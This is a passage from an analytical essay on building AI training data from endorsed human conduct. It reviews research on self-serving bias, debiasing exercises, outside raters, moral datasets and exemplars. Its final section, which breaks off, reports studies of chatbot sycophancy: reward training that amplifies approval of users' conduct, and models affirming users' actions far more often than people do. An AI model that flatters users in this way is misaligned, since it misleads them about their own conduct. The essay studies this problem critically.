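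We can't tell from the survey whether the presidents believed in their lists. They were answering researchers rather than bargaining, but a negotiator may stick to the official position out of habit. The roles also weren't assigned at random. A person who already thinks teachers are underpaid is more likely to become a union president, so some of the difference may have existed before either side had a position to defend.

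### Managers who remember doing better

David Huffman, Collin Raymond and Julia Shvets (2022) studied managers who repeatedly competed for bonuses and learned after each contest how they had ranked. Despite this feedback, the managers remained too optimistic about their next result, and they remembered past results as better than they had been. Managers with more flattering memories also made more overconfident predictions.

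Huffman and his colleagues tested managers' memory of performance, not of moral conduct. Amelio and Zimmermann (2023), in *Motivated Memory in Economics*, list the study's delay as three months and note that the managers received a reward for accurate recall. They also note that its design can't establish cause. A manager might be optimistic because she misremembers, or she might misremember because she is optimistic and guesses.

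Still, the managers' errors persisted even though the firm repeatedly told them the truth. A developer therefore can't rely on ordinary experience to correct people's opinion of their past conduct. Warning contributors in advance that they will be asked to recall it might work better. Amelio and Zimmermann report that selective recall seems to disappear when people know they will be asked to remember, and that much higher stakes also reduce it, though the underlying studies mostly tested memory of feedback.

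### Ethicists who eat meat

Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) asked professors about their moral views and then about their behaviour. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of the professors outside philosophy, and this difference could be due to chance.

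The ethicists were three times as likely as the professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, and if they had lived by that view, their dinners should have differed much more from those of the other professors. These percentages don't prove that any individual ethicist is inconsistent, because all the meat-eaters could belong to the 40 per cent who didn't condemn eating meat, but that would be a strange coincidence.

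This is in some ways good news for anyone using an endorsement filter. Dissonance theory suggests that people who eat meat will come to think it acceptable, yet many ethicists seem to have kept a standard that they didn't meet. A filter that applied their stated principle would remove their beef dinners. But Schwitzgebel and Rust didn't ask the ethicists whether they endorsed those particular dinners, and someone who condemns eating meat may have an excuse for a particular meal, such as that the host had already cooked it.

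The answers about dinner are also self-reports, but the researchers could check what professors said about answering students' e-mails. Most professors in the survey claimed to answer nearly all of them. The researchers had already sent the professors e-mails designed to look as though students had written them, and professors in each group answered about 60 per cent. A few of the test messages may have landed in spam folders or looked suspicious, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A professor who believes that he always replies has nothing to disown when a developer asks about his e-mail, and he would find out about the students he ignored only if someone showed him their messages.

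## Experiments that try to make people judge themselves more impartially

A record can correct a professor's belief about how many e-mails he answers, but he may still judge the facts in his own favour. Before giving up on self-endorsement, a developer could ask people what they endorse in a way that makes them fairer to the other side. Psychologists and economists have tried several ways of doing this, mostly in negotiations and imagined dilemmas.

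### Listing the weak points of one's own case

The simplest approach is to warn people about the bias. Babcock and colleagues tried this with the Texas accident case, and the warning changed neither the size of the bias nor the number of settlements. Participants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. A note on an endorsement form saying that people tend to excuse themselves would probably not reduce Dana's bias either.

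The researchers then tried an exercise that had reduced other biases, such as overconfidence, in earlier experiments. Business students read the accident file as before, but in 23 of the 49 pairs, both students also read that litigants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge. Each of these students had to list the weaknesses in their own case, and the other side never saw the list.

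| | No exercise (26 pairs) | Listed weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The exercise cut the gap by almost four fifths, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. But with only 23 pairs, the estimate is imprecise, and the data are also compatible with a remaining gap of about $16,000.

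Some of the improvement may have come from the wording. The instructions told motorcyclists that awards are often lower than they expect, and drivers that awards are often higher. A student could have taken the hint and moved her prediction in the right direction without seeing the case any differently. The failure of the plain warning is evidence against this explanation, unless that warning gave less of a hint.

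A bigger problem for an endorsement filter is that these results concern forecasts of a judge's decision. In Stark and Milyavsky's experiment, people's sense of what was fair was more biased than their forecasts, so the exercise might help less with a question like "Was that all right?" The students also had 27 pages of testimony in which to find the weaknesses, and Dana would need the time sheets to do the same.

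Still, the result suggests that the kind of reasons a developer asks for matters. In the choice-blindness experiments, people who argued for an answer they had never given shifted their views towards it. Asking for reasons against an act at least pushes people away from endorsing it.

### Imagining that one could be anyone involved

Outside the laboratory, people usually know their role from the start, but they can still try to imagine that they don't. In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair principles for a society are the ones people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they were rich or poor, healthy or ill.

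In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) turned this idea into a two-step exercise and tested it in seven experiments with more than 6,000 people. Participants first imagined having an equal chance of being each person affected by a decision, and said what they would selfishly want. Then they judged the ordinary version of the case. In a dilemma like Push, where six lives are at stake, someone behind the veil has a five in six chance of surviving if the one person is pushed and a one in six chance if not. People who had done the exercise were more likely to approve of pushing. The exercise also led people to favour the more effective of two charities when donating real money.

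The veil of ignorance might have worked only because it made people think about numbers or about other people's positions. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) describes how an earlier paper, from 2019, tested this by asking 735 people about a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. One group imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger. The other imagined a nine in ten chance, which required the same calculation but wasn't impartial. The first group was more willing to let the car sacrifice its passenger. The second group had just had a selfish reason to save the passenger, so wanting to be consistent could have widened this difference, although the 2019 paper reports that anchoring on the first answer can't explain its results.

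Most of these experiments measured whether people chose the utilitarian option, the one with the best total outcome, which is not the same as being less biased towards oneself. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* considers the possibility that people who approve of sacrificing one person to save several are simply less averse to harming others. Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results. A developer who used the exercise might therefore be favouring one moral theory as well as removing a bias.

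The 2021 study is more useful here because its participants differed in what they stood to gain. They considered a doctor with one ventilator left and two patients who would each live to 80 if saved. One was 65 and had arrived first, and the other was 25. Behind the veil, someone with an equal chance of being either patient would gain an average of 7.5 years of life if the ventilator went to the older patient and 27.5 if it went to the younger one. The table shows how many participants in the larger of two experiments thought giving the ventilator to the younger patient was acceptable.

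| Age of participant | Without the exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The exercise removed the difference between age groups. But only 37 people aged 60 or over remained in the exercise group, and the researchers had preregistered a prediction about participants in general, not about age. About 45 per cent of those who did the exercise failed a comprehension check, compared with 13 per cent of the others, who had only one check to pass. When Huang and colleagues included everyone, the figure for older people was 33 per cent without the exercise and 55 per cent with it, which is still a large difference. Older people may also have favoured the first patient because they believe in queueing, in which case the exercise changed a principle they held rather than a bias.

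The exercise would be less decisive for Dana. If she had an equal chance of being herself or Ravi, her split would give her either 650 or 350 euros, an average of 500, the same as an even split. A selfish person who didn't mind risk would have no preference between the two splits. Behind the veil, Dana would also still have her beliefs about the work. If she thinks one person did much more, she may decide that this person should get more, whether or not she turns out to be that person.

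### Choosing a rule before learning one's place

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) report five online experiments with 2,508 people in Britain. Each participant harvested trees for money in one of four fields, some much denser than others, and chose a rule for an AI assistant. Under one rule, the assistant would help whoever was worst off. Under the other, it would collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had the best fields. Some participants chose after learning which field they had. Others chose before, so they really didn't know their position and didn't have to imagine not knowing it.

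In four of the five experiments, people who didn't know which field was theirs were more likely to choose the rule that helped the worst off. In the second experiment, with 890 people, their odds of choosing it were 2.6 times as high. The effect disappeared in the fifth experiment, where the researchers called the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results, so the effect may depend on describing a rule in words people recognise as moral.

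After the round, each participant received a new field at random and said which rule she would now choose. For some, the rule that had just helped them would now cost them money. In the second experiment, among such people who had chosen to help the worst off, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen without knowing their field kept the rule, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known. For the rule of maximising the harvest, the figures were only 29 and 33 per cent.

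The 66 per cent doesn't prove that ignorance made anyone more principled. Those who knew they had a poor field had a selfish reason to choose the rule that helped poor fields, so we would expect many to drop it when their luck changed. People who chose without knowing their field had no such reason, so a larger share of them probably believed in the rule from the start. The second choice was also hypothetical, so keeping the rule cost nobody any money.

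For a filter, it may be enough to know which principles people hold when they have nothing to gain, even if asking doesn't change them. Weidinger and colleagues argue that not knowing their position also prompts people to think about fairness. In the first experiment, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5 per cent for their attitude to risk. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have mentioned fairness because it suited the rule they had picked.

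### Treating one's own problem as someone else's

In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) tested whether most people reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own, and whether they reason better about their own when they think of themselves in the third person. The title refers to King Solomon, who was famous for advising others wisely but managing his own affairs badly.

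In the first experiment, 104 students imagined either that their partner had been unfaithful or that a friend's partner had. They answered questions about what they would want to know, whether they would look for a compromise, how far they considered other people's perspectives, and how many ways they thought things could turn out. The researchers combined the answers into a score for wise reasoning. Students who thought about a friend scored much higher, and the difference between the two groups accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores.

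In the second experiment, some of the 120 students thought about their own problem using "I" and "me", while others used their own name and "he" or "she". The third-person group reasoned more wisely, and the difference between the groups explained about 6 per cent of the variation. A third experiment, with 469 adults who imagined a betrayal by a friend or relative, found the same difference, but it explained only 1.5 per cent of the variation. People aged 60 to 80 reasoned no more wisely about their own problems than people aged 20 to 40.

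Grossmann and Kross write that self-distancing eliminates the gap between reasoning about oneself and about others. In their combined analysis of the last two experiments, the remaining gap was 0.15 standard deviations, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, from −0.98 to 1.28, is too wide to tell whether the gap was gone.

Frank and MacDonald (2018) reanalysed the data from the second experiment. With help from the original researchers, they could account for the published values, although some could be reproduced only in the software used at the time. The reanalysis checked the calculations but didn't test whether new participants would respond in the same way. One broader theory of why distance changes thinking holds that people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time, space or relation to themselves. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports that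 19 of 20 published studies of this theory failed to replicate, with 6,513 participants in total. Those studies didn't test talking to oneself in the third person, so the technique may work for some other reason.

All the participants imagined that they or a friend had been wronged, so none of them were judging their own wrongdoing. If Dana has wronged Ravi and thinks about "what Dana did", she may consider how Ravi sees it, which would help. But participants also score higher on the scale for wanting to know more about the circumstances, which someone who has done wrong can use as an excuse.

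### Checking one judgement against another

In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May reject the view that moral reasoning mostly supplies excuses for what people already think. They cite an experiment in which students in an ethics class studied an argument either for vegetarianism or for giving to charity. Over the following weeks, those who had studied the argument for vegetarianism bought more meatless meals with their meal vouchers. The effect was small, but it was a change in behaviour rather than in stated opinion, and a later study replicated it.

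Kumar and May's most relevant argument concerns consistency reasoning, in which a person applies her reaction to one case to another unless she can find a morally relevant difference. For example, someone who thinks it wrong to treat dogs cruelly may come to think the same about pigs. They think this explains the order effect in Push and Switch. People who have just condemned pushing someone see that diverting the boxcar also sacrifices one person for five, and many then condemn that too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took the same result as evidence of bias.

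Kumar and May concede that reasoning from principles is a source of rationalization. People can read a principle strictly when it condemns something they already dislike and loosely when it would condemn them, or they can choose whichever of several principles suits them. The workers who preferred equal shares after seven hours and equal hourly pay after ten may have been choosing the principle that suited them.

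Consistency can lead people to extend an excuse to others as easily as it can help them recognise it as an excuse. Schwitzgebel and Ellis's newsstand customer was consistent when she decided that the man in the café could keep his extra change too. More thinking doesn't necessarily help either, since a forced delay didn't help the philosophers, and people judged their own selfishness most harshly when they were too busy to think about it. These findings are compatible with the lawsuit results, because people left to think freely can look for excuses, whereas the students had to look for weaknesses.

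For the same reason, the order of the cases probably matters. If Dana judges a stranger's uneven split before her own, she has less at stake in her first verdict. If she judges her own first, she may excuse it and then extend the excuse to the stranger. Judging the stranger first should work better for people who have not already excused themselves for the same thing, and Dana may have excused herself on the day she divided the bonus.

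Other people can help keep reasoning from becoming self-defence. Kumar and May's main example is Megan Phelps-Roper, who left the Westboro Baptist Church, notorious for its hateful pickets, after long discussions with people she had befriended on Twitter. They pointed out inconsistencies in her beliefs, and she listened because they were friendly. Kumar and May conclude that reasoning works best between people who differ but trust each other. Someone filling in an endorsement form alone has no trusted person to point out inconsistencies.

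### Turning the exercises into questions

None of these experiments asked people to judge a wrong they had actually done, so the designs below extrapolate from the evidence. They show how a developer might use each exercise on a case like Dana's.

| Exercise | What Dana sees | What she answers | What she doesn't know | Source of bias it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak points | Her split and the time sheets | What counts against the split, then whether she approves | Nothing is withheld | Selective use of evidence |
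| Veil | A neutral account of the work and the split | Which split she would want if she might be either person, then whether she approves | Nothing, but she imagines not knowing her role | Favouring her own position |
| Rule first | A description of the project before it starts | How to divide the bonus after equal work | Who will divide it | Bending the principle |
| Third person | Her split | Whether what "Dana" did was fair | Nothing is withheld | Seeing only her own side |
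| Matched case | A stranger's similar split, then her own | Whether each was fair, and what relevant difference there is | That her own case comes next | Judging herself by a looser standard |

The weak-points exercise has the largest measured effect on a self-serving judgement, though the evidence is one small experiment. It also suits Dana's error, which is about who did the work. Choosing the rule first would suit people who agree on the facts but pick a convenient principle. The veil and the matched case both need a fair description of the act, which someone without a stake would have to write, because Dana's own description would be biased.

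Even a large improvement might not be enough. Suppose the weak-points exercise reduced the endorsement rate for uneven splits from 80 to 50 per cent and left the rate for even splits at 95 per cent. In the office where 70 of every 100 people take more than half, the filter would then keep 35 uneven splits and 28.5 even ones. A system that copied them would take more than half about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent without the exercise. If self-criticism also made people doubt their fair decisions, so that they endorsed only 85 per cent of even splits, the system would take more than half about 58 per cent of the time.

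The exercises also depend on effort. The business students took their weaknesses seriously partly because their grades depended on the negotiation, whereas a contributor who is paid for each approved act has an incentive to write down something trivial and move on. A developer could test an exercise by giving it to a random half of the contributors and comparing how often each half endorses the same kinds of act. The test would need some cases in which records establish who did what, because a lower endorsement rate is an improvement only if endorsement falls more for unfair acts than for fair ones.

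## Studies of third-party raters as a replacement for self-endorsement

Several of these exercises need someone without a stake to describe Dana's split fairly. A developer who has found such a person could ask her, instead of Dana, whether the split was all right. Economists call such people impartial spectators, a term from Adam Smith, who wrote in 1759 about judging conduct as an informed bystander would.

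### Judging without a stake

Konow (2006), in *Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder?*, tested whether spectators agree more when they know more. Spectators have no stake in the outcome, so they have no reason to use extra facts to build excuses, as people with a stake can. He gave university students eight short cases and asked what should happen. Some read a brief version, and others read the same text with extra facts.

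In one case, which resembles Dana's, Adam and Bill earn $100 for a job on which Adam worked longer. Students who knew only that gave Adam about $60 on average. Those who also read that Adam had worked eight hours and Bill three gave him $73.40, almost exactly his share of the hours. In another case, taken from the Texas accident, students acting as judges awarded the motorcyclist an average of $55,157 when they didn't know his losses, and $33,245 when they read that he had lost about $15,000 in earnings and medical costs.

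The extra facts brought the answers closer together in all eight cases, and significantly so in all but the Adam and Bill case, where many students with the brief version had already guessed that Adam did 60 per cent of the work. Konow had chosen the extra passages by trial and error, keeping those that changed the average answer, so the shift in the averages means little. The increase in agreement is more informative because he didn't choose the passages for producing it. Agreement was still far from complete, with the better-informed students' awards to the motorcyclist having a standard deviation of about $20,000.

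Other students in the same project answered six of the cases as someone with something to gain, such as a worker at a polluting mill or a person living near it. When they had few facts, the two sides' answers were almost 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and the spectators' average lay between them in every case. Relevant facts cut the gap to less than three points, but it was eight or nine points when students also read irrelevant facts, such as what a labour union and a homeowners' association wanted. A rating form should therefore give the hours each person worked and leave out whose side their friends took. However, the stakes in these cases were imaginary, and the students who negotiated over the Texas accident remained biased after reading 27 pages of testimony.

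Having a personal stake doesn't always change what people consider fair. *Just Luck* (Cappelen, Konow and colleagues, 2013) studied how people think money should be divided after some have taken risks. Most favoured some redistribution afterwards, and many distinguished between inequalities due to luck and those due to choices. This was true both of spectators and of people whose own money was involved. Outside raters may therefore help more by applying the same principles more evenly than by holding better ones.

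### People who know the person they judge

A colleague who has worked with Dana for years knows her better than a stranger does, and usually has less reason than she does to defend her conduct. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* reports a survey of honesty, humility and proneness to guilt in pairs of people who knew each other well. People's descriptions of their acquaintances agreed moderately well with the acquaintances' own descriptions, even after the researchers accounted for similarities between the two people. But people also projected their own level of moral character onto the other person, so a colleague who pads his expenses may assume that everyone does.

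Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since a colleague may have formed his opinion of Dana partly from what she says about herself. Self-description is a poor guide to behaviour. Dong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 111 studies that found only a small relation between how important people said being moral was to them and how morally they acted. This doesn't establish that acquaintances would predict behaviour better. A fair comparison needs self-reports, acquaintances' reports and an independent record of the same people's conduct, such as audio recordings of their ordinary days.

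Even an accurate opinion of someone's character can mislead a rater about a particular act. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, Dana concluded that she had probably done more of the work because she thought highly of herself. A friend who thought as highly of her would conclude the same. Acquaintances may be more useful for describing what happened, or for suggesting whose conduct is worth recording, than for approving single acts.

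### Datasets of outside verdicts

AI researchers have already collected strangers' verdicts on a large scale. Many come from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict they were part of and ask who was in the wrong. Commenters can blame the poster, the other person, both or neither, or say they need more information. Nicholas Lourie, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi used the forum to build Scruples, a dataset of 32,000 anecdotes with 625,000 judgements, about 20 per anecdote. They kept the whole spread of verdicts on each anecdote, so a model could learn that people disagree about some cases.

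*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict common moral judgements. In one part, a narrator describes something he did, and the model must predict whether people would say he clearly shouldn't have. Online workers wrote about 10,000 short examples for this part, and another 11,000 longer ones came from Reddit. A different part, on character traits, includes a woman who knowingly leaves with too much change from a clerk. The fitting trait is "dishonest", a label that the newsstand customer who kept the 20-dollar bill would presumably reject.

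Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing, had several workers relabel each example, and threw out examples on which the workers often disagreed. This makes sense for a test of basic moral knowledge, but an endorsement filter has to deal with the cases this procedure excludes. Raters might well split over Dana's 650 euros, even though few people would defend Tom's lie. High agreement in ETHICS is therefore weak evidence that raters would agree about rationalizable vices.

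A developer could automate third-party judgements with a model like Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. Delphi gives a moral judgement on any act a user describes. Its creators trained it on about 1.7 million judgements, including some from Scruples and ETHICS, and published a peer-reviewed account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Such a model could rate millions of acts that nobody has time to review, but it would also repeat its raters' mistakes at that scale.

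Hendrycks and colleagues called the performance of the models they tested in 2020 low but promising, and language models have improved enormously since. But when a model is used as a filter, greater accuracy only makes it better at predicting what the raters would have said.

### What the rater doesn't know

ETHICS treats each description as containing everything a rater needs. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the narrator might be a firefighter rescuing someone. Forum posts contain more detail, but the person asking for a verdict chose it. In the stories Baumeister and colleagues collected, people who had angered someone tended to describe a single incident with an understandable cause. Dana's post might say that she stayed late for weeks while a colleague went home, and then kept 650 of 1,000 euros. A reader who approves is approving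 of her version of events. People who post on such a forum also have some doubt about what they did, or someone who disagrees with them, while Dana may have no doubts and nobody who disagrees with her.

Missing facts can also make raters too harsh on the agent. Mollerstrom, Cappelen and colleagues, in *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour*, studied people who think unequal pay is fair when it reflects performance but not when it reflects luck. When they couldn't tell which had caused an inequality, most of them moved towards equal shares. An outsider who doesn't know who did the work may therefore reject Dana's split. That would be the right verdict, but the outsider would reject the same split if Dana had done two thirds of the work. A system trained on such verdicts could learn to divide everything evenly, however hard each person had worked.

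Robertson and colleagues found that Americans judged the same choice less fair when a political opponent had made it. Developers should therefore remove names and affiliations from the descriptions they give raters, unless a rater needs them to judge the act, as when a manager shares a bonus with a friend.

### Outsiders from different places

Raters who have the same facts and nothing to gain still disagree, partly depending on where they live. In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden recruited about 1,000 spectators each in the United States and Norway to decide the pay of real online workers. In each pair, one worker had first received six dollars and the other nothing. Some spectators learned that luck had decided who got the money, and others that the more productive worker had earned it. For a third group, luck had decided it, but moving money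 between the workers came at a cost.

The cost made almost no difference, while spectators in both countries accepted much more inequality when it reflected productivity. But the Americans left an average Gini coefficient of 0.43 and the Norwegians 0.24, on a scale where zero means equal pay. Conservatives in both countries accepted more inequality than other people did, though this gap was smaller than the one between the countries. Because everyone knew where the inequality had come from, the difference between the countries must lie mainly in their spectators' standards. Americans were more likely than Norwegians to accept inequality whatever its source, and less likely to reject it whatever its source.

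*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extended the research to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries and found that people in different countries disagree mostly about inequality caused by luck. The view that only performance justifies inequality is most common in the West. Most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance, according to *Luck or merit?*, AlphaGalileo's notice of the study's journal publication in September 2026.

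Raters from one country can differ just as sharply. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) had MBA students at an Ivy League university divide earnings between other people. The students chose much more unequal shares than the average American, whether the inequality came from luck or merit, and cared much more about the cost of redistribution. A technology company that recruited raters from among its own managers might get similar verdicts, and its data would not show that other Americans disagree.

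A developer could discard the acts that raters disagree about, as ETHICS did, but the acts that remain will include any wrong that all the raters accept. If the developer keeps the spread of verdicts, as Scruples did, he can see where people disagree. He still can't tell whether the three people in 20 who object to an act misread it or were the only ones to notice what was wrong with it.

### The thousand acts with outside raters

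Suppose that half of the 200 rationalizable vices in the earlier example of 1,000 acts are personally excusable, like Dana's split. The other half are socially shared, meaning that most people in the society accept them, so a rater with no stake in the act accepts them too. Slavery was once such a vice, and eating meat may be one today. Most of the ethicists whom Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed condemned regularly eating the meat of mammals, but most of the professors outside philosophy did not. If the ethicists are right, a panel of the other professors would wrongly accept most beef dinners.

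Suppose that outsiders approve of 90 per cent of good acts, slightly fewer than the agents do, because outsiders lack context. Suppose also that they approve of 2 per cent of crude vices, 30 per cent of personally excusable vices and 90 per cent of socially shared ones. These rates are invented, like those for self-endorsement. The table shows how many acts each filter keeps.

| Who must approve | Good acts (of 700) | Crude vices (of 100) | Personally excusable vices (of 100) | Socially shared vices (of 100) | Vice as share of data kept |
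|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 700 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30.0% |
| The agent | 665 | 5 | 80 | 80 | 19.9% |
| One outsider | 630 | 2 | 30 | 90 | 16.2% |
| The agent and one outsider, independently | 598.5 | 0.1 | 24 | 72 | 13.8% |
| Three of five outsiders, voting independently | 694 | 0 | 16 | 99 | 14.3% |

Selecting data by an outsider's approval leaves less vice in it than selecting by the agent's own approval, mostly because personally excusable vice falls from 10 to 4 per cent of the data. But socially shared vice rises from 10 to 12 per cent, because outsiders approve of it more often than they approve of the average act. It makes up about three quarters of the remaining vice.

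Replacing self-endorsement with outside raters can make a large difference in a single situation. In the office where 70 people in 100 take more than half of the bonus, a filter using these raters would keep 21 uneven splits and 27 even ones. A system that copied the remaining splits would take more than half about 44 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent under self-endorsement. A system that inferred values from them and pursued the more common choice would now divide the bonus evenly.

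All this assumes that outsiders know what happened. If they see only the agent's account and therefore approve of 70 per cent of personally excusable vices instead of 30 per cent, vice makes up 20.5 per cent of the filtered data. That is slightly worse than self-endorsement, and the developer would probably trust the result more because a neutral person had approved every act.

The table's figure of 13.8 per cent for requiring approval from both the agent and an outsider holds only if, within each kind of act, one person's approval has no bearing on the other's, which is unlikely. Both are more likely to approve of Dana's split if it was 550 euros rather than 900. Both may also rely on her description, or find the same excuse convincing. At the other extreme, within each kind of act, whichever of the two approves less often might approve only of acts that the other also approves of. Requiring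 both approvals would then keep 630 good acts, 2 crude vices, 30 personally excusable vices and 80 socially shared ones. Vices would make up 15.1 per cent of these, about one percentage point less than with an outsider alone.

Agents may also approve of more than 80 per cent of their own socially shared vices, since nobody around them objects. If they approved of 95 per cent, even two independent verdicts would leave 15.5 per cent vice.

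Adding raters of the same kind has mixed effects. When five outsiders vote independently, the majority corrects many individual mistakes, so it approves more good acts and fewer vices that individuals might excuse. But if nine people in ten accept a wrong, a majority of five will accept it about 99 times in 100, which makes their shared opinion look more certain than any one of them was.

### Victims and mixed panels

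The victim of a shared vice is the person most likely to notice it. Suppose victims approve of 70 per cent of good acts, 1 per cent of crude vices, 10 per cent of personally excusable vices and 40 per cent of socially shared ones. Then 9.4 per cent of the acts they approve of would be vices, a lower share than for any filter in the table. I chose 40 per cent for shared vices because I assume many victims accept them, having grown up with the same norms as everyone else.

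Victims would also reject 210 good acts, and these rejections would not be random. An examiner who fails a weak candidate or a manager who refuses an unjustified pay rise has done nothing wrong, but the candidate or employee will rarely approve. Removing such acts from the training data would teach a system to give in to unjustified demands. Some wrongs, such as tax evasion, have no particular victim to ask. Stillwell and Baumeister also found that people who retold a story from the victim's side distorted it too.

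It may work better to treat victims as witnesses. A developer could ask Ravi how many evenings he worked, show his answer to an outsider beside Dana's account, and let the outsider decide. This would correct the forum's one-sided descriptions without giving Ravi the final say. But each act would take longer to judge, and the two accounts may conflict with no time sheets to settle it.

Mixed panels address shared vice by adding raters who don't share it. Suppose the developer adds a second group of five raters from a society where people find the vice strange, and each approves of it 30 per cent of the time. If a majority of both groups must approve, and their votes are independent, about 16 of the 100 socially shared vices pass instead of 99. But each new group with a veto also removes some good conduct that it finds unfamiliar. If ten groups each independently approved of 94 per cent of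 good acts, only about 54 per cent would be approved by all ten.

The harder problem is deciding whom to believe when the groups disagree. Norwegians might see the Americans' tolerance for unequal pay as a shared vice, and Americans might think the Norwegians unfair to people who work harder. A mixed panel reveals this disagreement but can't settle it. If the developer gives Norwegians a veto over pay and Indians one over gifts, he is relying on his own view of who is right about each, even though he set out to learn from approvals so that he wouldn't have to write down such principles.

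### Choosing people to imitate

A developer could look for admirable people and record what they do, instead of judging acts one at a time. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who thought people become virtuous through practice and habit. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) propose that imitating moral exemplars can solve the value alignment problem. In their view, a machine could learn what to value from other people's reactions, from reflecting on its own past acts, and from watching exemplars. The second method is close to self-endorsement, because the machine's own praise and blame serve as the reward. A machine that reflected as Dana does would reward itself for the 650 euros.

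Seeamber and Badea (2023), in *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent*, propose choosing moral exemplars and filtering their acts. A group first chooses people it considers virtuous, either in general or in one field. The developer keeps only the acts that comply with duties set in advance, and a review board then considers the foreseeable consequences. Seeamber and Badea also suggest drawing on Confucian and Buddhist virtues when choosing exemplars, which might make them less likely to share one society's faults.

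Neither paper tests its proposal, but the selection model suggests what exemplars could add. Suppose 1,000 of their acts consist of 880 good acts, 10 crude vices, 30 personally excusable vices and 80 socially shared ones. Vice is then 12 per cent of the data before any filtering, which is less than remains in ordinary people's conduct after any filter in the table. Filtering the exemplars' acts with one outside rater reduces it to 9.3 per cent. Nearly all the remaining vice is socially shared, because I have assumed that exemplars are only slightly better than their neighbours at noticing vices that everyone accepts.

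Exemplars can also supply examples that no filter can, such as a manager in Tom's position telling the truth about the bonus. But a developer would need examples of admirable people under real temptation, and such people may avoid the situations in which others go wrong.

Training an AI on the behaviour of moral exemplars would also require finding them. Asking people how moral they are is a poor method, because their answers only weakly predict their behaviour. Asking their colleagues may be better, but colleagues can confuse virtue with charm or status, and someone with a good reputation may have worked hard to get it. The people choosing the exemplars also apply their own standards. Choosing the wrong person matters more than misjudging one act, because everything that person does then enters the data as endorsed behaviour. It would be safer to choose people for particular kinds of conduct.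 For example, a manager could be chosen for how she divides bonuses if her staff still think she is fair after seeing the time sheets.

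## Studies of how users rate AI that approves of their conduct

Outside raters take time and money, but chatbot companies can collect users' ratings almost for free. Suppose Dana asks a chatbot whether the bonus was split fairly. One reply says that she earned her 650 euros, and another asks how many evenings Ravi worked. If she gives the first reply a thumbs-up, the company can use her rating to train later versions. But her rating is partly a response to what the reply says about her, whereas a paid rater comparing the two replies would have no conduct of their own to defend.

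Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily "sycophancy". Studies of sycophancy are the nearest thing to a large trial of training AI on approval from people with a stake in its answers.

### How ratings change a model

Preference training fits a reward function to people's choices between pairs of replies. In the most common version, the probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B is

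*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))),

where *r* is a reply's reward. Further training then makes replies with high rewards more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that in the ideal case a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(β*r*), where β measures how hard the developer optimises. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) This has the same form as the share formula in the selection model.

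For example, suppose 60 per cent of users prefer the reply that approves of Dana's split, and the model initially approves half the time. The approving reply gets a reward 0.41 higher, the logarithm of 60/40. With β at 1, the trained model approves 60 per cent of the time. With β at 5, it approves 88 per cent of the time, the same result as five rounds of filtering. A modest preference among users can therefore produce a strong tendency to approve in the model. If the model had initially approved only 5 per cent of the time, training with β at 5 would raise that to 29 per cent.

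Shapira and colleagues prove that light optimisation increases sycophancy when agreeing replies get higher rewards on average than correcting ones. Under heavy optimisation, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can increase it even if agreeing replies get lower rewards on average. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and predicted which way the models' behaviour would shift. The researchers define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, but the proof applies to any behaviour, including approval of a user's conduct.

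### How often models approve

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

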